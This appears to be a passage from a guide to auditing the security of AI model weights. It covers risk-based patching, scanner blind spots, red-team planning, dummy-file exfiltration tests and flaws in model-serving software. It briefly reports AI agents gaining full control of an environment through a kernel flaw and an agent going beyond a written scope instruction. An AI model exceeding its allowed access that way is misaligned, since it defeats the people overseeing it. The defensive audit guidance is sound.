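In June 2026, CISA told federal civilian agencies to rank flaws by practical risk instead of CVSS score, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies now consider whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate attacks that use it, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to repair the worst flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* describes these as flaws that meet all four conditions, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities*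 (2026) reports that three are enough. At one agency CISA analysed, 1 per cent of flaws would need repair within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update.

If the hypothetical developer adopted this rule, the backup server's flaw could probably wait, because the server is not open to the internet and the flaw is not in the catalogue. An AI developer needs to ask a fifth question: does the machine hold the weights, or anything that gives access to them?

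Keeping a machine off the internet also protects it less when AI agents run on it. CISA's August additions included a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, that an outside attacker can use only after getting onto the machine. Agents often have that access already, because they run code on a company's machines as part of their work. According to SC Media, AI agents reportedly used the flaw to gain full control within an OpenAI environment.

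### Repairing and rescanning

Software updates fix vulnerabilities, but CISA warns that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor" who has already broken in (ABA Banking Journal, *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities*, 2026). CISA's new rules require agencies to check the most serious cases for signs of an earlier break-in.

For model weights, checking whether someone has already exploited a vulnerability can matter more than installing the update that fixes it. If a backup server's software was out of date for a year and the network logs go back only 30 days, nobody can tell from the logs whether a thief copied the weights in the first eleven months. The assessment should record this.

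The tester then repeats the scan with the same settings and a working login. If the login has expired, the scanner cannot read the installed software, and the finding may disappear even though the flaw remains. The tester should also rescan the serving nodes after a restart, because a node that loads an old disk image will bring the flaw back.

Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to look for the root cause as well. The backup server missed its updates because it was not in the inventory. Besides updating that server, the developer could prevent similar cases by requiring every machine to have an inventory entry before it joins the network.

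### Faster discovery with AI

AI was a major reason for CISA's new rules. In the agency's judgement, AI is "vastly increasing" the pace at which people discover vulnerabilities and is shortening the time between the release of an update and the first attacks. An update helps attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the supplier repaired. CISA's 1 per cent and 60 per cent figures concern how urgently one agency needs to make repairs, and do not measure how many flaws AI has found.

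Even so, the agency's judgement is another reason not to scan only on a fixed schedule. With monthly scans, the invented developer could miss a new flaw for about 30 days, ten times CISA's shortest deadline. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning*, which copies NIST's control, calls for extra scans when new vulnerabilities that may affect a system are identified.

Repairs may be harder to speed up than scans. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. The order does not bind AI developers, but it may affect their suppliers. FedRAMP (2026) set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for adopting its own matching rules, so the invented developer's cloud host would have to follow them to keep its federal authorisation.

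Testers can also use an AI model to read the developer's own code and look for new flaws, whereas a conventional scanner mostly looks for flaws already in its database. The tester still has to confirm the model's findings. The developer also needs to know where the model runs, because sending the weight store's code to an outside service creates another copy of sensitive material.

### What payment-card scanners missed

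Testing scanners on a system with known flaws is the most direct way to measure what they miss. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) did this with scanners that online shops use to show compliance with the PCI DSS standard. They built a shop called BuggyCart, with customer accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment system, and planted 35 flaws in it.

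A remote scan could in principle find 29 of the flaws, and the card industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. A remote scan could not find the other six flaws because they concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers. Similarly, an external scan of the invented developer would not show whether it encrypts its backups.

The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the card industry's security council. Each company scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers fixed only what that company required and ordered another scan to get the shop certified.

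| Service | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None of their scanners detected that the shop accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, or found two flaws in the login pages, each with a CVSS score of 9.8, that would let an attacker send commands to the database. The companies also excused some of the flaws they did find. All six detected that the database was open to the internet, but only two made the shop close it.

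The best scanner also reported a database flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to pass the scan. Price was a poor indicator of quality. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 a year and Scanner 4 cost $495, but both used the same scanning system.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran a lighter test on 1,203 real shopping and payment sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm it. Careless banks may have let some sites operate without a proper scan.

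The measurements date from 2019, and scanners may have improved since. They also cover only external scans of websites, so their detection rates do not apply to a scan with a login inside an AI developer's network. An auditor can still use the same method. At the invented developer, the auditor could put an outdated program on a spare node and a fake key on a test server, then check whether the assessment reports them. The planted flaws should change each time. The card industry's council told the researchers that it constantly updates its own test sites so that scanning companies cannot learn the answers.

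### Estimating what remains

An auditor can also estimate the number of undiscovered flaws by having two teams search the same systems separately. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws in the invented developer's systems, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team B found 6 of team A's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 findings imply a total of 20:

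total ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had 7 findings in common, the estimated total would be about 17, and with 5 it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that the teams' results are independent, so team B is no more likely to find a flaw that team A found than one that team A missed. Shared tools break this assumption because both teams easily find what the tools detect and miss what they don't. Their lists therefore overlap more, and the estimated total comes out too low. If 8 of the findings had matched, the formula would give a total of 15, with only one flaw still unseen, even if the true total was still 20.

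The payment-card study shows how large this error can be. Scanner 2 found 21 flaws and Scanner 5 found 16, all of which Scanner 2 had also found. The formula therefore gives (21 × 16) ÷ 16 = 21 flaws in total and none unseen, but the shop had 29 that a remote scan could find. All six services together found 22, only one more than Scanner 2 alone. Two teams that rely on the same AI model may well have the same problem.

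The estimate can also be too high. If one team focuses on networks and the other on code, few of their findings will match, and the formula will predict many flaws that don't exist. The auditor should therefore give both teams the same scope, ask them to use different tools, and keep them from seeing each other's notes. Even then, some flaws may be too well hidden for either team to find, so it is safer to read the result as "probably at least four" than as "four".

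### Signs of a weak assessment

An auditor can check the quality of a finished assessment fairly quickly, starting with the list of machines it covered. If the invented developer's report covers 391 serving nodes with no explanation for the missing nine, or includes no storage servers, a low number of findings is weak evidence that the systems are secure.

The next check is whether the scanner logged in to every node. A report may describe a scan "with credentials" even if the login failed on, say, 60 of 400 nodes. Those nodes will probably appear to have fewer vulnerabilities than the rest, because the scanner could inspect less of them. The scanner's logs usually record the failures.

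Auditors should be most sceptical of old findings, because a developer can close them on paper without repairing anything. An engineer marks a flaw as an "accepted risk", or closes the ticket because a repair is planned, and next year's scan reports the same flaw under a new number. The auditor should sample closed findings, starting with those nearest the model weights, and ask for the rescan that confirmed each repair. If the backup server's entry is marked "closed: replacement ordered", someone should go and see whether the old server is still running.

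## Penetration tests of the systems that hold model weights

A penetration test of the invented developer would show whether an attacker could use the outdated backup server and the key stored on it to reach the model weights. For SL2, RAND requires an accredited outside firm to carry out such a test before the company regards the system as secure.

CISA has published two long accounts of how its own red team's attacks unfolded. Neither target was an AI company, but the weaknesses, such as old passwords and forgotten servers, could exist in any large network.

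### Two CISA operations

In July 2024, CISA (2024) described an attack on a federal agency in advisory AA24-193A. Four months later, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024), advisory AA24-326A, described an attack on an organisation that runs critical infrastructure.

| | Federal agency | Infrastructure organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | No notice to the defenders | The organisation asked for the test |
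| Length | About eight months, three of them joint work with the defenders | About three months |
| Way in | An unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing message | A web server with a known flaw and a leftover remote-control program |
| What the testers reached | The whole Windows network, its most sensitive systems and partner organisations | The whole Windows network and several sensitive business systems |
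| What the defenders noticed | Nothing during the attack phase | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA had reported the flaw; little on Windows |

At the agency, the team gained control of one part of the network through the web server but got no passwords for the rest. It found another way in by sending staff a phishing message. The team then found a former employee's file of passwords on a shared drive, and nobody had changed the passwords of two powerful accounts in more than eight years. After reaching its objectives, the team imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention, and the defenders still did not notice. CISA also reports that a bug in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. An AI developer with similar monitoring could lose a lot of weight data before anyone noticed.

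At the infrastructure organisation, the team sent phishing messages to 13 employees. One ran the malicious files, but a security control blocked the attack. The team then found a program on a web server that let anyone who knew about it run commands there. The program was apparently left over from earlier security testing. The organisation's security staff had already reported the server's flaw, but managers had made fixing it a low priority.

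CISA considered the opening so dangerous that it immediately reported the problem, which alerted the defenders. Over several weeks, the defenders reduced the testers' access to four machines. This shows that they could respond well once they knew where to look, but not that they would have found the testers on their own.

In both cases, security work had helped the attackers. At the agency, the team captured the password of an account that ran vulnerability scans and used it to gain unrestricted access to one whole section of the network. A developer should therefore treat scanning accounts, and anything that testers leave behind, as possible routes to its weights.

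Mitch and colleagues found from the websites of several commercial testing firms that an engagement typically lasts two to three months. They argue that longer operations uncover weaknesses that shorter ones miss. The two CISA cases only partly support this. CISA spent nearly 200 days on the agency, but its three-month test also reached sensitive systems, and the testers had spread to several servers within a week of getting in. Extra time matters most for testing how long an intruder could stay unnoticed.

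### Planning the test

Planning begins with threat intelligence, which is information about who might want the weights and how they usually attack. The hypothetical developer claims protection only against OC3 attackers, so it does not need the classified reports on particular states that some government teams can use. A commercial firm might propose two scenarios. In one, a criminal group buys a contractor's password. In the other, an engineer with debts agrees to copy the weights for money.

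The testers should have an objective that they either achieve or don't, such as copying a marked file out of the weight store. To achieve it, they have to combine weaknesses into a complete attack, and if they fail, they can show which step stopped them. If they are asked only to find weaknesses, they could produce a long list without establishing whether an attacker could steal the weights.

The rules of engagement for this test would cover at least the following:

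- **Targets.** The testers may attack the weight store, serving nodes, training cluster and backup server. The developer asks the cloud host for permission to include the backups. CISA notes that ordinary tests and audits rarely examine routes between organisations, partly because of legal agreements, although capable attackers value them.
- **Limits.** The testers may not interrupt the public API or alter a training run. They do not bribe or threaten anyone; a volunteer lends them an engineer's account instead.
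- **Contacts.** Two managers who know about the test are on call day and night, and can tell the security staff whether a suspicious event belongs to it.
- **Urgent findings.** The testers report any opening that a stranger could use the same day, even if doing so gives the test away.
- **Removal.** The testers list every account, program and key they create. Somebody outside their team checks afterwards that all of them have gone.

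The contacts need enough authority to make the company act on an urgent finding. CISA promptly told its contacts at the federal agency about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available update and did not investigate the affected machines thoroughly. An investigation should have led the defenders to the red team.

### Choosing where the testers start

Testers who start from the internet with no credentials can measure the outer defences but, like the testers of European banks, may fail to get past them. The infrastructure organisation's testers might also have failed if nobody had left the program on its web server.

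An "assumed breach" test starts with the testers already inside the system, for example with an ordinary engineer's account or control of one serving node. At SL3, RAND would give the outside team employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any further access that lets it test more of the system. A patient criminal could work out much of the design over several months without being given the documents, and an insider may know it already. Giving testers the documents saves time that the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

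Starting testers from different points also helps to test each defence separately. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system. Testers who attack only from outside can't test the layers behind the first one that holds. At the invented developer, testers should also receive a valid approval to copy the dummy file, to see whether the speed limit would still work if somebody had corrupted the approval process.

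With three testers and twelve weeks, the developer could allow four weeks for trying to break in from outside and eight for testing from inside. If the testers have not got in by the end of the fourth week, they receive an engineer's account. The auditor records when they received it, as with any other help given to the testers.

### Secret, announced and cooperative tests

Keeping a test secret from the security staff makes it more realistic, as in the European tests of banks, but the staff may waste time on it or do real damage by shutting down a system to stop a threat that does not exist. An announced test is safer, and the testers can examine more controls in a week because they can ask questions, but it gives very little evidence of how well the developer detects attacks.

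In a "purple team" exercise, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together. The attackers carry out one step, the defenders look for traces of it, and both adjust the monitoring until it detects that step. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government testers start this way with AI companies, which may worry about exposing intellectual property, disrupting their operations or attracting regulators' attention. A purple team exercise is probably the quickest way to improve the defences, but it cannot measure how well they worked beforehand.

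CISA therefore had good reason to attack the federal agency in secret for about five months before spending three working with its defenders. If the joint work had come first, the defenders would have known what to look for.

During the test of the infrastructure organisation, the defenders removed much of the testers' access. Both sides then agreed that the defenders would watch and report without blocking anything. This let the test continue, but anything the testers reached afterwards does not show that they could have reached it with the defenders trying to block them. An audit report needs to give the date of every such change.

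### Testing a theft without moving the weights

The testers should never take a copy of the real weights. The copy would sit on computers that the developer does not control, so the test could itself cause the loss it was meant to prevent. The auditor can set up a substitute:

1. The auditor fills a 1 TB dummy file with random data and stores it beside the real one, with the same format, encryption and access permissions. A hidden mark identifies the file if it later turns up somewhere else.
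2. The auditor puts a random code in a small file with the same permissions as the weights. Testers who can report the code have shown that they could have read the weights, without opening them.
3. The testers try to send the dummy file to a server that the developer owns but keeps outside its network. They record when each transfer starts, how fast it runs and when it ends.
4. The auditor compares these times with the alerts that the security staff received.

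The rules should also require testers to stop as soon as they gain permission to read the real file, find signs of another intruder, slow a training run or the public API beyond an agreed point, or send out the agreed amount of data.

A test that sends out a dummy weight file can fail to trigger an alert that theft of the real weights would trigger. If the monitoring software recognises weight files by name or digital fingerprint, the auditor has to add the dummy to its watch list. The amount of data sent can also matter. Sending 50 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second takes about 11 hours, far less than sending the full file, but it would not set off an alert that starts at 100 gigabytes. The auditor should check the alert settings before choosing how much to send.

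After the test, the dummy file could stay in place as a decoy. RAND includes decoys at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. Employees have no reason to open the copy, so any attempt to read it raises an alert. Many experts doubt that decoys work, so a decoy should not replace the alerts on the real file.

At SL4, RAND adds two tests focused on the last step of a theft. In one, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for ways out. In the other, a program inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. At the hypothetical developer, such a program could report a new opening on the day engineers created it. But it would miss the private backup link if it tried only the public internet, so the tester also has to make it try every known link to a supplier.

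Auditors have little guidance on how to run either test. Mitch and colleagues list both among the most important measures that lack an explicit standard. NIST's catalogue does have a control that requires exfiltration tests, but it lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Thiergart and colleagues include this control in their SL5 draft.

### What to record at each control

The testers should keep a record for each control they meet, whether or not they get past it.

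| Control | What the testers try | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Access approval | Request a full copy from a single account, then look for a way round the approvers | Who approved it, how quickly and why; any route that needed no approval |
| Encryption keys | Find a usable key outside the key-management system | Where the key was, which accounts could use it, and whether its use left a log entry |
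| Insider safeguards | Make unusual requests from an ordinary engineer's account | Which request first led somebody to ask a question, who asked, and how long it took |
| Outbound data limits | Send the dummy file by each route, then by several at once | Speed and total volume, where the limit operates, and the time of any alert |

The auditor can compare these records with RAND's measures. At SL3, every full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people can make copies. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that gives access to the weights. The delay is meant to stop an intruder who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The testers could propose a harmless change overnight from one borrowed account, approve it from another, and check whether it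 takes effect before the delay has passed.

Encryption protects the weights only as well as the developer controls the keys. Experts told RAND that some staff, for example in a legal department, may have emergency access to all the relevant keys, which would bypass several other defences. The testers should ask for a list of these people and include their accounts in the test. Under the SL5 draft, developers would keep keys in a part of the AI processor that the host computer cannot read, so controlling the host would no longer be enough to obtain them.

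Insider safeguards are the hardest of these to test in a few weeks. RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A test can establish whether staff know where to report a concern, but it can't reproduce the slow change in a colleague's behaviour that might prompt a report.

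A penetration test report should include failed attempts because they show which controls worked. At the federal agency, an identity management system blocked several common ways of using stolen credentials. The team got around it partly by using accounts that were not enrolled in it. If the report had mentioned only the team's success, the agency might have replaced a control that mainly needed to be extended to more accounts.

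### How long the copying would take

Dividing the size of the invented developer's weight file by the speed of the connection gives the first column of times below.

| Speed limit | Full file, 1 TB | Compact copy, 250 GB | Smallest useful copy, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9.3 days |
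| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The other columns matter because a thief may not need the whole file. If the developer stores each parameter in 16 bits, a 4-bit copy would take up 250 gigabytes, and RAND reports that such copies still perform decently. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual file size, which gives the 100-gigabyte column.

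These figures undermine the agreed criterion that staff must close a route within a day. At 10 megabits per second, 108 gigabytes could leave in that time, which is 11 per cent of the full file, 43 per cent of the compact copy and the whole of the smallest one. The developer needs a lower limit or a much faster response.

A bandwidth limit has to apply to the total across all routes, because a thief can use many routes at once. If each of the 400 serving nodes had its own route out at 10 megabits per second, a thief who used them all would have 4 gigabits per second and could copy the full file in 33 minutes.

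In RAND's example for SL4, hardware must limit the total data leaving in a year to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB file, that is the 12.7 kilobits per second in the last row. The invented developer's limit is almost 800 times higher and would let 39 complete copies leave in a year.

RAND's example limit of 12.7 kilobits per second would be extremely hard to apply to a busy public service. At four or five bytes of text per token, it allows roughly 350 tokens a second for all customers together, or less than one for each of the 400 nodes. RAND acknowledges that setting the right threshold needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues, who also rely on a hardware limit, state the underlying assumption that the model must be much larger than the output that has to leave. A developer can meet that condition more easily in a weight store or research cluster than on machines that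 serve the public.

An auditor should also check how individual allowances add up. For researchers who work directly with the weights at SL3, RAND suggests a total allowance of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, but also mentions 1 gigabyte a month per researcher and up to 50 accounts. Fifty such allowances come to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a 1 TB file. One intruder might control many of these accounts, though 50 researchers are unlikely to conspire.

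Even if the dummy file never transfers faster than 10 megabits per second, testers need to try again from an administrator's account when the limit is set in software, because an intruder with those rights might raise it. The test does not cover someone carrying a disk out of the building or using the model's answers to imitate it.

The main weakness of a speed limit is that it only delays a theft, so somebody still has to notice it. CISA's team went unnoticed at the federal agency for about five months, long enough to copy a 1 TB file at 1 megabit per second, which takes about 93 days. If the 8 gigabytes that left in one afternoon took four hours to transfer, they averaged about 4.4 megabits per second, so the hypothetical developer's limit would not have slowed them. A typical commercial test would end before a 93-day transfer finished, so the testers have to start the transfer, wait for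 an alert and calculate how long the rest would take.

### Joint review and retest

After the attack, the testers and defenders compare their records. The testers' notes might show that they opened the backup server at 10:05, found the key at 10:40 and began copying the dummy file at 11:15. The defenders then look for traces of each event. They may find that a log recorded the use of the key but nobody received an alert, which is easier to fix than a missing log.

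CISA's team left the tested agency's system logs intact so that the defenders could investigate everything. The agency understood the full extent of the intrusion only after it combined logs from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. CISA also found that bureaucracy and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders. At the invented developer, one team might keep the network logs while another manages the weight store and the cloud host holds its own records. A joint review would show how long it takes to combine them.

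The retest should repeat the original attack and then vary it. CISA criticised the agency for relying on known signs of attacks, such as particular files. If the invented developer responded to the test by blocking the testers' programs, the same attack would fail but a slightly different one would succeed. The tester should therefore use different tools, try other accounts with the same permissions, and look for the misplaced key on other servers.

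It also helps to check that a repair removed the attacker's access and not just the entry point that was found. The infrastructure organisation took the compromised website off the public internet but left the server running. A week passed before the defenders established that somebody had used the server to enter the internal network and declared an incident. At the invented developer, deleting the key from the backup server would not be enough, because the testers might have kept a copy, so the retest should confirm that the old key no longer works anywhere.

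### What AI developers have disclosed

Most public information about outside penetration tests of AI developers indicates only that the tests take place. Mitch and colleagues report that Microsoft and Google have in-house red teams that assess the companies' overall security. They are less definite about newer companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, saying only that some "appear to engage" outside testers to check their networks periodically. The Anthropic and OpenAI announcements they cite are about red-teaming models, so they are weak evidence about network testing.

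A statement that a test took place shows that the company paid attention to its security, but gives almost no evidence of how secure it is. A published result would include the tester's name, the dates, the systems covered, the starting access, whether the testers reached the objective, what the defenders noticed and what the retest confirmed. CISA published most of this for both of its targets without naming them. The public saw only a broad summary of the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, and that pilot did not test weight theft.

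Readers also need to know which level of attacker the company was preparing for. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weight security, interprets Google DeepMind's framework to mean that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A developer could pass the outside test that SL2 requires without showing that it can protect its weights from crime syndicates or dishonest employees.

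Mitch and colleagues suggest that government testers publish anonymised findings from AI companies, as the NSA and CISA did in 2023 with common errors in large organisations' networks. Developers would learn what to repair, but customers and regulators would still not know how any one company had performed.

### AI agents and the frequency of testing

Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military teams carry out test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use employees' credentials, physical intrusion, unpublished software flaws and state methods that commercial testers cannot replicate, and companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly. Four tests a year would catch changes sooner than one. But unless the tests overlapped, each could last at most three months, so they would reveal less about intruders who stay hidden than CISA's longer operation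 did.

AI agents could fill some of the gaps between these tests. Suppose the invented developer changes its network every week and hires three testers for twelve weeks once a year, or 36 person-weeks. Most changes would go untested for months. If agents repeated the known attacks after every change and a human tester spent one day a week checking the results, the developer would get 52 narrow tests a year for about ten extra person-weeks of human work, plus computing costs. It would still need the annual test to try new kinds of attack, physical entry and deception of staff.

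Attackers can use the same technology. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources, and warns that defenders may adopt new tools more slowly because they need evaluations and approvals first.

The agents also need tighter control than human testers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a written instruction to stay within scope is not a sufficient safeguard. The developer should run testing agents on a network that cannot reach anyone else's systems, give them credentials that expire after each run, and let a person outside the testing team shut them down.

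An agent's report also needs independent confirmation. The random code beside the weights helps, because an agent that only claims to have reached the store cannot supply the code. The auditor should change it before every run, in case the agent finds an old one in its notes.

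## Tests of model-serving systems

The invented developer can block almost everyone from its weight store, but not from its 400 serving nodes. To answer a customer, a node must hold the decrypted weights in memory and accept text from strangers. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the complete weights. A node can therefore offer customers a narrow interface that returns only answers, which makes the node easier to protect. Testers try to get something else through this interface, such as the weights, another customer's data or control of the machine.

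### The path of a request

A request first reaches the API gateway, which checks the customer's key and permissions. A scheduler groups it with other customers' requests and sends the batch to an inference server, the program that runs the model on accelerators (specialised processors, usually GPUs). Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes two stages. In "prefill", the accelerator processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache. In "decode", it uses those results to generate the answer.

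A system can also keep part of the cache for later. Each new request in a long conversation repeats everything before it, so reusing the stored results saves a great deal of computing, as Cloudflare's *Powering the agents* explains. Batching and caching make the service faster and cheaper, but they can also put many customers' data in the same memory.

| Stage | Failure the auditor looks for | Evidence that settles it |
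|---|---|---|
| API gateway | An ordinary account can change settings or read other customers' keys | A tester tries the administrative functions from the weakest type of account |
| Scheduler | One customer's requests stall or crash the service for others | Response times and errors while testers send overlapping requests |
| Inference server | A request makes the server run an attacker's commands | Software versions on every node, and the result of an attempted break-in |
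| Accelerator | A program on a shared machine reaches another customer's data or model | A tester with one account tries to read a marked file in another |
| Cache | One customer's text appears in another's answer | Prompts with unique marks, and a search for those marks in other accounts' answers |
| Logs | Staff or suppliers can read prompts and keys, or keep them too long | Searches for marked prompts after the promised deletion date |

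### Gateways and inference servers

Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* covers two flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to reach models from several AI providers. Anyone with an account could take over the gateway, which stores the company's keys for every provider. One flaw was a missing permission check, so an auditor who only read the settings would have seen a properly limited account. Check Point, the security firm that found the flaws, recommends including gateways in penetration tests and testing whether limited users can exceed their permissions.

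*U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an earlier LiteLLM flaw within days of its publication in 2026. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 8 May and set a repair deadline of 11 May, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The developer therefore needs someone to follow security announcements for each component it uses, in addition to running regular scans.

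A break-in at the inference server is worse because the server already holds the weights. The cloud-security company Wiz found three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an attacker without a login could combine them to take over the server, steal models, read customers' data or alter answers. In 2026, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, turned out to have a flaw that also allowed a takeover. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

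Both attacks began with an error message that disclosed details of the server's memory. Testers can look for such leaks without breaking in, by sending faulty requests to a test node and reading the replies. They should also check which functions are switched on. The vLLM flaw affected image and video input, so a company offering only text services could have avoided the risk by disabling that input.

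A scan with a login would find flaws like these only after the supplier had announced them. Nvidia released its fix for Triton 81 days after Wiz reported the problem, and until then even customers who had installed every update were vulnerable. This is a good reason to run an assumed-breach test that starts with control of one node. At the invented developer, that node already holds the complete weights, so the main remaining protection against theft is the limit on outgoing data and the alert attached to it.

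### Separation between customers

A developer that rents space on shared machines relies on the host to keep customers apart. Hosts often run each customer's programs in a container, which has its own files and settings but shares the core of the operating system with other containers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the Nvidia software that connects containers to accelerators. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to take over the whole machine and reach every other customer's data and models. Wiz advises companies to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as virtual machines.

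Wiz also points out that this repair is just as urgent on machines that aren't exposed to the internet, because the attack arrives inside a container. CISA's ranking rules would therefore underrate the flaw on machines with no public address. With the host's permission, an auditor could open two accounts, place a marked file in one, and have a tester try to read it from the other. If the contract promises the developer dedicated machines, the auditor should be able to confirm this from the host's allocation records.

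Customers' data can also mix inside a single inference server. In August 2026, Cloudflare, which runs open models for its customers, published *Smaller, faster, safer*, part of which covers protecting the cache that requests share. Later that month, one of the models it runs began to include text from other customers' requests in its answers. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, counts 155 such answers between 27 August and 9 September. An outside researcher reported the problem through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme.

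Two faults together caused the leak. Cloudflare let customers send prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the machines processing them held only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference but expected SGLang, its inference software, to reject anything too long. Instead, a bug in SGLang let old cache contents into the answer. According to Cornelißen, inference software usually overwrites the cache without clearing it first because that is faster. Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes, which indicate whether a request succeeded but not whose text is in the answer. To find the leak, testers would have had to fill the cache with marked text from one account, send a prompt near the advertised maximum from another, and look for the marked text in the reply.

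Some failures appear only when requests overlap. To find them, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built GRIEF, a tool that repeatedly changes the timing and combination of valid requests that any customer could send. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* reports 15 potential vulnerabilities after eight hours of testing on each of vLLM and SGLang, with a very small model. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reports that the count was 16 by July, of which the software's developers had confirmed 10.

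Seven of the confirmed flaws broke the separation between requests. One gave a request a wrong value copied from another user's request. Another flaw made unrelated users wait 1,361 times longer for the first token and then stalled their requests completely, while the server reported no error.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has leaked, so GRIEF replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions, finds the first token that differs, and compares the probabilities of the two tokens. If the replay gives the new token a probability of 51 per cent and the original 49 per cent, a tiny numerical difference could explain the change, so GRIEF discards the result. If the probabilities are 98 per cent and 0.1 per cent, something in the server probably interfered.

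The hypothetical developer should run such tests on a replica, because they could halt the public API. The replica needs the same memory limits as the real service, or it might not reproduce a mismatch like Cloudflare's. The auditor should also read customer complaints about strange answers. Brachfeld reports that users often mistake leaked or corrupted data for something the model made up.

The table gives the dates for four of these flaws and the test most likely to have found each one.

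| Component | Consequence | Disclosed | Fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton inference server (Wiz) | Takeover of the server, theft of models | 4 August 2025 | 4 August 2025 | Penetration test of the server program; after disclosure, a scan with a login |
| Nvidia container software (Wiz) | Access to other customers' data and models | 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 | Penetration test that starts inside an ordinary container |
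| vLLM inference server (Orca Security) | Takeover of the server | 2 February 2026 | By the same date, in version 0.14.1 | Faulty requests on a test node; after disclosure, a scan with a login |
| Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 service (Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026)) | Other customers' text in answers | 26 October 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Marked prompts of maximum length from two accounts |

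### Administrators, logs and outside hosts

An administrator of a serving node may be able to read its memory, change its network rules and switch off its logs. Encrypting the weight file does not keep the administrator from reading the weights in memory, because the node has to decrypt them to use them. The auditor should list everyone with such access, including staff at the cloud host, and have a tester borrow one account. The tester tries to read a marked value in memory and then delete the log of that attempt. If the logs go straight to a system that the administrator cannot alter, the deletion should fail even if the read succeeds.

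Monitoring tools can unintentionally expose servers to attack. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers with an Nvidia monitoring tool that anyone on the internet could query without a login. Anyone could see which accelerators the servers had and how busy they were. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions that an attacker could use to crash the monitoring and perhaps slow the models. Nvidia published a security bulletin on 28 July 2026.

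An external scan would have found these servers, but only if its scope included them. At one host, Voltage Park, customers had installed every exposed copy of the tool themselves, so the host could have passed an audit of its own systems while its customers' monitoring was publicly accessible. The invented developer's own audit therefore has to cover everything it installs on rented machines.

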